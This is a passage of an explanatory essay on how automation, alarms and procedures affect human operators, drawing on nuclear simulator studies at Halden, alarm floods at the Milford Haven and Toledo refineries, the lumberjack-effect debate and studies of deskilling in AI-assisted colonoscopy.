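These measures all help people decide better under time pressure, but designers can also remove the pressure. Germany has long required automatic systems to handle the first 30 minutes of any accident a plant is designed to withstand, without human help. Newer reactors can go much longer. Westinghouse's AP1000, two of which began operating in Georgia in 2023 and 2024, can keep its core cool for 72 hours after such an accident with no operator action or outside power. That is about 30 times as long as the valve at Three Mile Island stayed open. The reactor relies mainly on gravity, evaporation and the natural circulation of water and air.

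An early action can also change how much time a crew has. In the simulated accident with the diverted water, the reactor would shut itself down within about a minute of losing its main water supply. Crews that shut it down before then had 45 minutes to start emergency cooling, while crews that waited for the automatic shutdown had 13. The earlier shutdown left more water in the steam generators.

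Designs of this kind protect against people who do nothing or act late, but less well against people who promptly do the wrong thing, as happened in 1979. To guard against such mistakes, a plant also needs rules or interlocks that make it hard to turn off a safety system.

### The same fault made harder

The changes came in over the same few years, so accident records can't show how much each one helped. No other American power reactor has melted down since 1979, but meltdowns were rare before then too. Simulators are a better test of how well crews using the new procedures cope with complexity.

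Bye and colleagues report on one such test, part of the International HRA Empirical Study at Halden in Norway. Human reliability analysis (HRA) is the practice of estimating how often people will fail at a task. In late 2006, 14 crews, each with three licensed operators, faced a simple and a complex version of the same fault. The operators came from one plant, where they had worked for an average of 21 years. Each crew first trained for about eight hours on the simulator, which used screens instead of the panels they knew.

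The fault was a broken tube in a steam generator, which lets radioactive water leak into the steam side of the plant. The crew must find and isolate the leaking generator, then cool the reactor and lower its pressure to stop the leak. In the simple version, radiation alarms signaled the leak almost at once. In the complex version, a steam pipe broke at nearly the same moment and the radiation instruments failed.

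| Task | Simple: average time | Simple: failures | Complex: average time | Complex: failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identify and isolate the leak | 16 min | 1 of 14 | 27 min | 7 of 14 |
| Cool the reactor | 8 min | 1 of 14 | 7 min | 0 of 14 |
| Lower the pressure | 7 min | 1 of 14 | 6 min | 2 of 14 |

All 14 crews took longer to isolate the leak in the complex version than in the simple one, and the slowest needed 45 minutes. Every crew eventually found the leak. Failure mostly meant missing the deadline, which was 20 minutes in the simple version and 25 in the complex one. Under a 20-minute deadline, 13 of the 14 crews would have failed the complex version.

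The complex version added a second fault and also took away the most useful instrument, so part of the delay comes from missing information. The cooling results are another reason not to treat complexity as a single scale. In the simple version, crews could choose between two ways of cooling the reactor, and four crews used the more powerful one so hard that a protection system shut off the steam lines. In the complex version, the broken pipe had already ruled out that method, so crews had only one option and fewer ways to go wrong.

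Symptom-based procedures had reduced the need for diagnosis but not removed it. In the complex version, most crews identified the leak by interpreting the rising water level in one steam generator, rather than by reaching a step that directed them to the right procedure. One step required crews to check for radiation, but they could see no sign of it because the instruments were not working. Some crews had already noticed the odd water level but carried on because the literal answer at that step was "no". Another crew decided to change procedures but first let a safety margin run out so that the written condition would be met.

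Near the end of the complex version, the researchers came close to recreating Three Mile Island. A relief valve stayed slightly open after the crew had closed it. For half of the crews the indicator showed "open", and for the other half it showed "closed". The crews had five minutes to close the backup valve:

| Indicator | Closed the backup valve in time | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "Open" | 7 of 7 | Average of 50 seconds |
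| "Closed" | 0 of 7 | One just under 6 minutes, three after 18 to 33 minutes, three never |

If the indicator had made no difference, a split this clean in this direction would occur by chance in one of 3,432 random allocations. After twenty-seven years of better procedures and training, a false valve indicator could still mislead crews. The test was harsh, though, because the leak was small and the pressure gave most crews little reason to suspect anything for the first five minutes. Two of the three crews that never closed the backup valve still recognised fairly early that water was escaping. Only one crew failed to understand the problem for most of the simulation.

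Crews did better on another test from the same project, a total loss of water to the steam generators. *Assessment of HRA Method Predictions against Operating Crew Performance* explains that the procedure called for emergency cooling once the level in two of three steam generators fell below 12%. In the complex version, two gauges stuck just above 12%, so the readings could never meet that condition. All ten crews observed still set aside the literal rule and started the cooling within 25 minutes of the steam generators running dry, the looser of the two deadlines.

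Teamwork often separated good crews from poor ones in the tube-rupture tasks, but years of experience didn't. In the weaker crews, supervisors were too passive or too absorbed in details, or one operator acted without telling the others.

### Turning complexity into an error rate

Engineers who assess a plant's risks need a number for human error. A common method in the United States is SPAR-H, which Blackman, Gertman and Boring (2008), in *Human Error Quantification Using Performance Shaping Factors in the SPAR-H Method*, present as a way to calculate error rates from the conditions people work in. It starts from a base rate and multiplies it by a number for each of eight factors, including complexity, stress and available time:

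error probability = base rate × *m*₁ × *m*₂ × … × *m*₈

The reference entry *SPAR-H* gives base rates of 1 in 100 for diagnosing a problem and 1 in 1,000 for carrying out a known action. In the manual, high complexity has a multiplier of 5, so a highly complex diagnosis fails 0.01 × 5 = 5% of the time if everything else is normal. High stress doubles that to 10%. Missing or misleading instruments multiply it by another 50, which would give an impossible 500%. When three or more factors are unfavourable, the method therefore uses a correction, where *M* is the product of the multipliers:

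error probability = (0.01 × *M*) / (0.01 × (*M* − 1) + 1)

With *M* = 5 × 2 × 50 = 500, the result is 83%. Half of the Halden crews missed the deadline for isolating the leak in the complex version. An analyst who counted only complexity would have predicted 5%, and one who also counted stress and the dead radiation instruments would have predicted 83%. The prediction therefore depends heavily on whether the analyst anticipates what information the crew will lack.

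Boring and Blackman traced the method's multipliers to older tables of human error and, where those had gaps, to expert judgement. Multiplying the factors for complexity and stress can count the same difficulty twice, since complex situations tend to be stressful.

Thirteen teams produced 14 sets of predictions for the tube-rupture tasks, two of them with SPAR-H, before seeing the crews' results. Taken together, the predictions ranked the harder tasks correctly, but many greatly underestimated the failure rates for the two hardest: isolating the leak in the complex version and spotting the open valve behind a "closed" indicator. One team, using a method called ASEP, predicted failure rates of 3.7% and 2.5% for these tasks, but the actual rates were 50% and 100%. Even without the highest and lowest prediction for each task, predictions for the same task differed by a factor of up to 100.

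Fourteen crews are too few to measure a low error rate, but enough to reveal a large underestimate. If no crew fails, the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere across about three orders of magnitude. But if the true rate were 5% and crews failed independently, seven or more of the 14 would fail only about twice in a million trials. The strict deadlines explain some of the gap, because real risk assessments often allow more time. They don't explain why the ASEP team gave the simple and complex versions of the isolation task almost the same rate, 2.7% and 3.7%. The team had looked at the main steps of the procedure and missed the substeps where crews had to interpret conflicting readings.

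Dang, Bye and colleagues, who wrote the overall conclusions, consider simulators a workable way to test such predictions. For now, the rankings are more trustworthy than the percentages, and neither can replace watching people attempt the hardest cases.

### Are such accidents inevitable?

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that no redesign of this sort could solve the problem. His theory rests on two properties of a system. Interactive complexity means several small failures can combine in ways that nobody foresaw and that operators can't see at the time. Tight coupling means one event leads quickly to the next, with little slack or time to intervene. A system with both will occasionally have a serious accident however careful its staff are, so he called such accidents "normal".

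Perrow also argued that complex systems need people on the spot who are free to investigate and improvise, but tightly coupled ones need quick obedience to central instructions, and an organisation can't fully have both. Extra safety devices, like the light at Three Mile Island, may not help, because each one adds parts that can interact. Perrow concluded that society should abandon nuclear power.

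Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, responded by studying organisations that ran hazardous systems with very few accidents, including aircraft carriers and air traffic control. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) found that carriers get around Perrow's dilemma by changing who makes decisions. Decisions follow rank during routine work, but during intense flight operations they pass to whoever knows most, and even the most junior person on deck can stop a landing. Crews train constantly, check one another's work and treat small errors as warnings. The Halden findings about teamwork are consistent with this account.

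This research is weak because it started from organisations with good records, and those records may have been partly luck. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan examined the American nuclear arsenal, which seemed to have an excellent record. He found a series of close calls, some caused by the safety measures themselves, and officials who had strong reasons to play them down. Perrow's theory has the opposite weakness, because it doesn't predict how often accidents should happen, so a long run without one can't refute it.

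Perrow's critics have the better case on Three Mile Island itself. Andrew Hopkins, another sociologist, argued in *Was Three Mile Island a "Normal Accident"?* (2001) that ordinary good management could have prevented the accident. The operators on shift could not have foreseen the combination of failures, but others had already seen most of it at Davis-Besse and had written down what to do. An organisation that treated small errors as warnings would have passed that knowledge on to the operators.

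Perrow was right that tight coupling leaves people too little time to correct a wrong diagnosis, but the coupling is less fixed than his theory suggests. Davis-Besse had the same fault as Three Mile Island and its operators made the same mistake, but the reactor was running at low power, so they had enough time to recover. A reactor that can cool itself for three days gives every crew that time, even if its faults are no easier to understand.

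## The Milford Haven refinery explosion and limits on alarms

Extra time helps operators only if they can use it to work out what is wrong. On 24 July 1994, staff at the Texaco refinery near Milford Haven in Wales had about five hours to find a blocked outlet, more than twice as long as the leak at Three Mile Island lasted. They didn't find it, and the resulting explosion injured 26 people but killed nobody. The Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, investigated the accident. Its summary, *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, lists a false valve reading, poor screens and an excessive number of alarms among the causes.

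### From the storm to the explosion

1. Shortly before 8 a.m., an electrical storm disturbed several parts of the refinery and started a fire in one of them. Staff shut down most of the site but kept the cracking unit running, which breaks heavy oil into petrol and lighter products.
2. In that unit, a valve on the outlet of a tall vessel called the debutaniser was shut, but the control system showed it as open. Pumps kept sending liquid in.
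3. Once the vessel was full, the liquid could escape only through the pressure relief system, which led to the flare, where the refinery burned off waste gas. A drum in front of the flare caught the liquid and began to fill. An earlier modification had reduced how fast the drum could empty, and nobody had properly assessed the consequences.
4. At 1:23 p.m. the drum's outlet pipe broke. About 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and found a source of ignition some 110 metres away.

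As at Three Mile Island, operators trusted an indicator that was wrong about a valve. They could still have found the fault by comparing the flow into the debutaniser with the flow out, but this was hard because no screen gave an overview of the process. HSE's investigators recommended adding displays that show whether as much material is leaving the plant as entering it. Such a display reveals a blocked outlet even when the valve's indicator is wrong.

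### How long an alarm takes

The investigators counted 275 alarms in the 11 minutes before the explosion, or one every 2.4 seconds. Two operators were on duty, so even if they had divided the alarms perfectly, each would have had less than five seconds to read an alarm, find the right screen, decide what to do and do it.

*Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), a guide from the Institution of Chemical Engineers' Safety Centre, assumes that an operator needs about ten minutes per alarm. At that rate, 275 alarms would take two people 23 hours. This figure is a little too high, because the ten minutes include waiting for the plant to respond, during which an operator can deal with something else.

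An experiment at Louisiana State University gives a better idea of the limit. Students ran a simulated pipeline while alarms arrived at 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 per ten minutes. According to Chemical Processing's *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?*, they responded equally fast at the four lower rates and significantly more slowly at 20. Uhack (2010), in *Empirically evaluating and developing alarm rate standards*, calls the decline between 10 and 20 severe. Alarms at Milford Haven arrived at about 250 per ten minutes. Professional operators can surely handle more alarms than students, but not twelve times as many, and a refinery in trouble is harder to understand than a simulated pipeline.

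### Why more alarms can mean less detection

Operators at Milford Haven faced 275 alarms in 11 minutes. Nobody planned this overload; engineers add alarms one at a time, each for a good reason. Risktec's *No Need for Alarm?* explains that companies began to cite alarms in their safety cases as protection against specific faults, just as modern control systems made alarms easy to add. Process Engineering's *Managing alarms to eliminate overload* (2002) partly blames the overload at Milford Haven on the safety culture that developed after the 1974 explosion at Flixborough, a British chemical plant.

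Engineers justify an alarm by the fault it is meant to detect, but other faults can set it off too. Suppose a plant has 20 possible faults and one alarm for each. If every fault triggered only its own alarm, the operator would see one alarm and know the cause. But if each fault disturbs the whole plant and triggers all 20, an operator with time to check ten at random has only a 50% chance of reaching the one that identifies the cause. Adding a second alarm for every fault lowers the chance of reaching any particular alarm to 25%. In general, if *n* alarms arrive and the operator has time to check *c* of them at random, the chance of reaching the critical one is *c*/*n* (or 100% if *c* is larger than *n*).

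All of these alarms may be correct. A low-flow alarm after a pump stops is correct because the flow really is low. So each alarm in a plant can have an excellent hit rate and false alarm rate when tested alone, and the operator can still miss the alarm that matters. The same arithmetic applies to a person who gets repeated approval prompts from an AI agent.

Alarm priorities are supposed to show operators where to start. At Milford Haven they were almost useless, because 87% of the system's 2,040 alarms were classed as high priority. If each of the two operators could handle one alarm a minute, they could have handled 22 of the 275 that sounded in the last 11 minutes, giving any particular alarm an 8% chance of being handled. If those 275 had the same mix of priorities as the whole system, about 239 were high priority, and starting with them would have raised the chance for each to just 9%.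 If only 5% had been high priority, there would have been about 14, and the operators could have handled them all.

Even a correctly prioritised alarm can go unanswered for several minutes. On 20 September 2022, operators at a refinery near Toledo, Ohio, received 3,712 alarms in 12 hours, according to the US Chemical Safety Board's *Fatal Naphtha Release and Fire at BP-Husky Toledo Refinery* (2024). At 6:10 p.m. a high-priority, colour-coded alarm warned that liquid was filling a drum meant for fuel gas. Another 55 alarms sounded before anyone in the control room radioed the workers outside at 6:17. Two of those workers later drained the flammable liquid onto the ground, where it caught fire at 6:46 and killed them both.

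The seven-minute delay probably didn't determine the outcome, since the operators still had almost half an hour. The more serious failure was that they never worked out where the liquid was coming from. The board concludes that closing one valve could have prevented or lessened the disaster, and that the alarms contributed by overwhelming and distracting the people who could have closed it.

### Targets and rules for alarms

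Three documents set the usual standards. EEMUA 191 is a guide from a British-based association of industrial equipment users, ISA-18.2 is an American standard, and IEC 62682 is an international one. The first two date from 1999 and 2009, according to ABB, a maker of control systems. All three treat alarms as a limited budget of attention. IChemE Safety Centre lists their main targets, which the two refineries' figures put in perspective:

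| Measure | Target | At the refineries |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms per ten minutes | About 1 | Toledo, January 2022: 0.8 |
| Most alarms in any ten minutes | 10 | Milford Haven: about 250; Toledo: 281 |
| Share of time in an alarm flood | Below 1% | Toledo, day of the fire: 69% |
| Share of alarms with high priority | About 5% | Milford Haven: 87% |

An alarm flood is a burst of alarms that arrive faster than an operator can read and act on them. The industry counts more than ten alarms in ten minutes as a flood, which agrees well with the student experiment.

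To meet these targets, a plant has to remove alarms or stop them from sounding together. The most useful rule is that every alarm must have a defined response. HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?* adds that operators must have enough time to respond before the situation gets worse. If nobody can name an action, the message belongs in a log or on a status screen. Applying the rule is slow because a team has to review the alarms one at a time, so plants with a fairly good system often start with the few alarms that sound most often. Many of these "chatter", or switch on and off as a reading fluctuates around its limit. A short delay can stop this, as can requiring the reading to move clearly back inside the limit before the alarm resets. Chattering is dangerous because, as Stanton notes in *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff*, operators tend to acknowledge a repeating alarm before finding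 out what caused it.

Removing useless alarms leaves some that are useful at other times but redundant when they follow from a known event. When a compressor stops, the system can suppress the low-flow and low-pressure alarms that are bound to follow and show only the compressor alarm. This could greatly reduce the number of alarms. *Employing Eye Trackers to Reduce Nuisance Alarms* describes an analysis that found two alarms would have been enough during a three-day alarm flood.

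The layout of the alarm display also affects performance. Automation World's *Consortium Reports New Findings on Alarm Rates* reports that, at the highest alarm rate in the Louisiana experiment, students did about 40% better when the display grouped alarms by priority than when it listed them by time. Process operators often say they prefer the list by time, so designers who rely only on operators' stated preferences may choose the worse display.

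### What happened when operators got fewer alarms

Counting alarms before and after a clean-up is easy, but it doesn't show whether people make better decisions. Chemical Processing's *How Good Are Techniques For Handling Abnormal Situations?* describes a rare test of whether they do. Eleven working operators from a Canadian ethylene plant used a realistic simulator of their process. In every run, a refrigeration compressor stopped, and the operator had to make the plant safe. The operator also had to discover that a valve they had tried to close was still open, although the display showed it as closed.

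Each operator faced the emergency both with about 250 alarms and with about five, the number left after the system suppressed those that the plant's condition made irrelevant. The researchers also varied the automation. A program called "safe park" could carry out most of the routine steps, which cut the operator's control actions from about 120 to eight. The researchers measured how hard the work felt to operators and how much gas went to the flare before they found the bad valve.

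With five alarms, operators reported a much lower workload, but about the same amount of gas went to the flare. Automation reduced both workload and flaring. The abstract of the journal version, *Impact of alarm management and automation on abnormal operations* (2022), is more favourable to the alarm changes. It covers three alarm designs rather than two and reports that alarm design significantly affected workload and performance. The two accounts may be compatible, because the researchers used a single statistical test for workload and flaring, so a large effect on workload alone could make the combined result significant.

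Fewer alarms seem to have made the job easier, but they didn't clearly help operators find a hidden fault. The test may understate the benefit because the operators knew in advance that a valve would fail. In a real plant, fewer alarms might help most by giving operators a chance to suspect that something else is wrong. Eleven people are also too few to rule out a modest improvement.

### How often plants meet the targets

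Nobody seems to have published a recent survey of the whole industry. Research for HSE in 1998 found that the problems at Milford Haven were widespread and preventable, according to Human Factors 101's *Alarm management*. Alarm floods that last for hours, with hundreds of alarms every ten minutes, are common, according to the trade magazine Chemical Engineering. Hills compared two companies' alarm records with the standards and found a tendency to assign high priority five to six times as often as recommended. If the limit was 5%, that would be roughly 25% to 30% of alarms.

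Toledo's record suggests that a plant can meet the alarm targets in quiet months but miss them when operators most need help. The refinery was in alarm flood for 0.18% of January 2022 and 0.30% of February, well within the 1% target, but for 1.32% of March. In July, when it restarted after maintenance, it was in flood for 13% of the month, or almost 100 hours.

The 1% target is also too loose. One per cent of a month is about seven hours, which could all fall on the same shift. HSE describes a barrage of alarms lasting five hours at Milford Haven, so the refinery could have met the target in the month of the explosion if the other days were calm. The Chemical Safety Board (CSB) asked the International Society of Automation, which publishes ISA-18.2, to add targets for individual floods, and the society has agreed, according to CSB's *Recommendation Status Change Summary* (2025). CSB reports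 that the Toledo refinery, now under a different owner, already measures its floods daily as well as monthly.

### Could suppression hide the alarm that matters?

Designers who suppress an alarm are deciding in advance that an operator won't need it, and they could be wrong. At Three Mile Island, closed valves blocked the backup pumps. A seemingly harmless rule that suppresses low-flow alarms whenever the main pumps are off would hide this fault. A better rule would suppress the alarm only for as long as the backup pumps need to get water flowing. In general, suppression is safest when one event fully explains an alarm and most dangerous when a second fault could produce the same reading.

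But operators in an alarm flood already miss most alarms. With the numbers from Milford Haven, two operators have an 8% chance of reaching the critical alarm. If suppression removed 90% of the alarms, about 27 would remain, and the operators would have an 80% chance of reaching the critical one if it was still among them. Suppression would therefore break even if it wrongly hid the critical alarm nine times out of ten, and a competent engineer should do far better than that. In a small upset with 15 alarms, the operators could deal with all of them, so hiding any could only reduce their chance of seeing the critical one. The case for suppression is therefore strong only where floods happen. In the simulator test, operators with five alarms did not run the plant noticeably worse than those with 250, which is some further reassurance.

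Engineers can also limit the damage from a bad rule. Operators can "shelve" a nuisance alarm, which hides it for a limited time before it returns automatically. Alarms that protect against major accidents go into a separate class, with extra testing, training and documentation, as HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* explains. Even then, in the lower of the guidance's two safety classes, an alarm and its operator together count as reducing a risk by a factor of ten at most, which assumes that they fail at least one time in ten.

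That assumption supports a principle HSE set out in 1997, that a plant's ultimate safety should not depend on anyone responding to an alarm. The Toledo refinery had overfilled the same drum in 2019 but had not installed engineering controls to prevent a repeat. Both refineries also kept units running through hours of alarms. At Toledo, the board thinks shutting the unit down, or circulating its contents without new feed, would probably have let the staff cope and find the valve. A long flood of alarms is good evidence that the operators no longer know what the plant is doing, so it should be a reason to stop the plant even if no single alarm requires it.

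## Experiments on how much of a task to automate

A refinery can shut down when its operators lose track of events, but an aircraft in flight can't, so someone has to be ready to take over if the automation fails. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that taking over becomes harder as the machine does more of the work. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about process plants and reasoned as follows:

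1. Designers regard operators as unreliable, so they automate every task they can specify. Operators keep the tasks that designers couldn't work out how to automate, and they also have to watch the machine.
2. People are bad at watching. Even a highly motivated person can't pay effective attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens.
3. Operators who only watch lose the skill of running the process by hand. Their timing gets worse, and they struggle to recall knowledge that they rarely use.
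4. They also know less about what the process is doing at that moment. Operators who ran a plant by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for it, but a sudden failure allows no such preparation.
5. When the machine does hand over, something unusual is probably wrong, so the operator needs more skill than normal running demands.

More reliable automation can therefore leave people less prepared to handle failures. Someone who works 1,600 hours a year with a system that fails once every 1,000 hours deals with a failure every seven or eight months. If the system becomes ten times as reliable, they deal with one about every six years. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training.

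Bainbridge also doubted that people could check a computer's decisions at all, calling this check "an impossible task". Companies install the computer because it can weigh more factors than a person can, and faster. So the operator can't repeat its work in real time, and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable.

### Gathering, analysing, deciding and acting

Later researchers divided automation into four stages, which roughly match the steps of an overseer's job. In a hospital, a machine might gather information by flagging abnormal readings, analyse it by suggesting a diagnosis, decide by choosing a treatment, and act by running the pump that delivers the drug. The machine can do more or less of the work at each stage. At the deciding stage, for instance, it might list options, choose one unless the doctor objects, or choose without asking.

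The degree of automation rises when a machine takes on later stages of a task or does more within a stage. A coding agent that reads a program, finds a bug, chooses a fix and applies it has automated all four stages. Some systems can't be clearly ranked against each other, because it is unclear whether doing all of the analysis counts as more automation than doing a little of every stage.

### The trade-off in 18 experiments

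In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. Students were the participants in 14 of them. Few of the original papers reported how large their effects were, so the researchers worked with rankings. For each experiment they ranked the conditions by degree of automation and by result, then calculated Kendall's tau. It is +1 if the two rankings agree completely, −1 if one reverses the other, and 0 if they are unrelated. The averages were:

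| Measure | Experiments | Correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Manual performance after it breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload reported by participants | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

With more automation, people did better in normal operation and tended to find the work easier, but they did worse when they suddenly had to take over. Wickens calls this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder. Results for situation awareness were the least consistent. It got worse in five experiments, did not differ in four and improved in two.

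Which stage of a task was automated seemed to matter a great deal. Six of the experiments compared systems that only gathered or analysed information with systems that also helped to choose an action. In this group, the correlation between the degree of automation and manual performance after a breakdown was −0.90. Onnasch and colleagues think choosing actions keeps people aware of the situation, so they recommend leaving people some role in deciding and acting where recovery from failure is a serious concern.

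The evidence for this boundary is weaker than the −0.90 suggests. Only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, and Manzey and Onnasch had worked on both. Rankings also show how consistently performance fell, but not by how much. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) gives the idea some further support. In its simulated weapons system, the computer found and identified targets, and pilots who kept the final decision to release a weapon responded faster when monitoring than pilots under full automation. Faster monitoring should help people notice a failure, though they still have to recover from it.

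Automating a decision can be worthwhile even if it greatly increases errors when the system fails, as long as failures are rare. Suppose that automation cuts errors from 5% to 2% of cases while the system works, but raises them from 20% to 50% when it fails. If all errors do equal harm, automating is worthwhile as long as the system fails in fewer than about 9% of cases. If errors during a failure do ten times as much harm, the limit drops to about 1%.

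### Nuclear crews who did not show it

*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) tested these predictions on licensed operators in a full nuclear plant simulator. The data came from a 2002 experiment at Halden, the Norwegian laboratory that later simulated the broken steam-generator tube. Eight crews of three worked through test procedures for the plant's pressure relief system, using a computerised procedure system with one manual setting and three increasingly automated ones. In every run, a valve stayed open when it should have closed.

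Crews with more automation had higher awareness scores, and Jamieson and Skraaning found no effect on workload or on how well crews dealt with the fault. If the trade-off applied, crews with more automation should have had less work, poorer awareness and more trouble with the valve.

Jamieson and Skraaning (2018) found further reason for doubt in three other nuclear experiments, which they reanalysed along with the first in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*. In a French simulator, automated procedures made routine work more efficient but did not affect participants' awareness, workload or performance during failures. That experiment was a weaker test, because most participants were engineers who worked alone and didn't have to use the procedure system. In a 2009 experiment at Halden, automation took a plant from a cold start to half power, and operators stepped in when something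 failed. The researchers searched for moments when operators had lost track and found 17 probable cases among 144 observations. After specialists examined those cases, Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the expected decline was absent.

The oldest experiment, from 1998, raised the more basic problem of how to measure the degree of automation. The researchers tried to calculate it for six realistic scenarios from how many automatic devices were active and for how long, but they could justify almost any classification depending on the formula. Researchers can vary the degree of automation by itself in a laboratory because the task is simple, but in a real plant the automation and the task change together.

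Jamieson and Skraaning also share Charles Perrow's view that simple and complex systems differ in kind, so results from simple tasks may not apply to complex ones. This is a good reason to be cautious about student experiments. But if complex systems are as unpredictable as Jamieson and Skraaning believe, a result from one nuclear simulator may not apply to other workplaces either.

### What the two sides dispute

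Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. They objected most strongly to how the experiment staged failure, because the valve failed but the procedure system kept working. A system that helps crews manage faults might well help them find a stuck valve, and more help could be better. The trade-off concerns what happens when the system itself stops or gives wrong advice.

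In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), Jamieson and Skraaning later used three aviation events to argue that such definitions of failure can be too narrow. Automation can do what its designers intended and still cause an accident because a sensor gives it false information. On Turkish Airlines Flight 1951, for example, a wrong altitude reading led the automatic throttle to cut the engines' power during the approach to Amsterdam. Jamieson and Skraaning are right that people need to cope with such failures. But in those cases the automation acts wrongly, whatever the cause, whereas the procedure system at Halden apparently did not. The experiment therefore shows more about whether automation distracts crews from faults in the plant than about whether crews catch the automation's own mistakes, which matters more for someone overseeing an AI system.

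The two sides also disagree about the awareness scores. After the run ended, operators had to identify which of the plant's readings were important. Wickens and colleagues object that an operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. Jamieson and Skraaning defend the measure because it responded to changes in the scenarios and had worked well in an earlier experiment on teamwork. The measure probably reflects some kind of understanding, but not the moment-to-moment knowledge a person needs to take over.

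Eight crews are also too few to rule out a trade-off. If the true average difference in performance between two settings were half a standard deviation of the crews' paired differences, a comparison would reach statistical significance less than a quarter of the time. Every run also had a stuck valve, so crews may have come to expect one. People often miss the first failure of a reliable system and then do better at spotting later ones.

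The operators' own ratings did fit the trade-off. They reported more difficulty staying involved as automation increased, and the pattern was statistically strong. Jamieson and Skraaning gave this little weight because performance had not changed. In such a small experiment, though, the ratings should count for something, even though operators' impressions can mislead, as when process operators prefer alarm lists that may slow them down.

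Jamieson and Skraaning have the stronger case on expertise and realism. When the automation stops, a licensed crew can rely on years of training, written procedures and colleagues, while a student who has practised a task briefly has little to rely on. Wickens and colleagues acknowledge that their meta-analysis had little data from professionals in realistic settings. Jamieson and Skraaning list six experiments in more realistic settings, none of which showed a significant loss of awareness or of performance after a failure. But some of those experiments were even smaller than Jamieson and Skraaning's own. One on routing drones had six participants, and another had three for each level of automation.

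The ethylene plant operators who faced a hidden valve fault also did better with more automation, although there too the fault was in the valve, not the automation. Wickens and colleagues point out that aviation accident reports often cite a loss of awareness as a cause. These reports show that experts can lose track of automated systems, but they can't show whether the same crews would have had fewer accidents with less automation.

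In *The Harder They Fall* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning stood by their conclusion and continued to warn designers about the lack of evidence from complex workplaces. That warning is fair, but they went too far in writing that the model has "little to offer designers" of complex systems, since their experiment could easily have missed a real effect. A better test would give many professional crews a procedure system that works for hours and then recommends one wrong step. It would compare how many crews notice the error at each degree of automation.

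### Do doctors lose skill when AI helps them?

These experiments last hours or days, so they can't test Bainbridge's claim that skills fade over months and years. The strongest recent evidence for it comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems mark suspicious spots on the screen. This automates only the early stages, because the doctor still decides what to remove.

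*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. Afterwards the AI was on for some days and off for others, in random order. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. The 19 doctors had each done at least 2,000 colonoscopies and had been in practice for almost 28 years on average. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before the AI was introduced and in 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

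A larger Norwegian study followed in June 2026. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, had 13 doctors work without AI, then with it, then without it again, over 5,013 colonoscopies. They counted patients with at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, a related measure that needs no laboratory test. The two studies found:

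| Doctors and measure | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced (adenomas) | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced (polyps) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, less experienced (polyps) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced Norwegian doctors found more polyps while the AI was on. The difference between their results in the first and last phases almost disappeared once the researchers adjusted for which doctor did each examination, so there was no sign that using AI had lastingly improved or reduced their skill. The experienced doctors' results didn't change significantly in any phase.

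The Polish detection rate for colonoscopies with AI suggests that something besides skill had changed. In an earlier trial, the same device increased detection by about a fifth. If doctors and patients had stayed the same, the rate with AI should have been about 34%, but it was 25.3%. Either the doctors did worse even with the AI on, or the later patients had fewer adenomas to find. A change in patients could explain both this low rate and the fall in the rate without AI.

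The patients may plausibly have differed between the two periods, because Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022 and the centres used the free capacity to see more people from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those with AI. The doctors may also have been more rushed, and the researchers had no data on how long the doctors spent looking. The decline remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex, but the records lacked the reason for the examination in 37% of cases. Doctors also found as many advanced adenomas per patient as before.

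If the doctors did get worse, they may have lost concentration rather than skill. Three months is a short time to lose a skill after almost 28 years, and Budzyń and colleagues suspect that relying on AI makes doctors less motivated and less focused when the AI is off. In that case, keeping the decision with a person may not be enough, since these doctors still made every decision.

The Norwegian result weakens the case for lasting loss of skill but doesn't disprove it. The confidence interval for experienced doctors allows a fall from 28% to about 23%, and the measure, polyps of 5 mm or more, excludes the smallest adenomas, which are easy to miss. Three of the seven less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. The experienced doctors had no measurable gain from the AI, so they may never have relied on it. *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical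 reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study, and listed seasonal variation and changes in the mix of patients as possible explanations for that study's result.

### Practice, handing back and clearer displays

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short time in each shift, or giving them simulator practice where that is impractical. A crude simulator can teach the basic behaviour of a process, but people need a realistic one to learn fast, accurate reactions. Nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so Bainbridge wanted training to teach general ways of solving problems. Bainbridge did not test these proposals.

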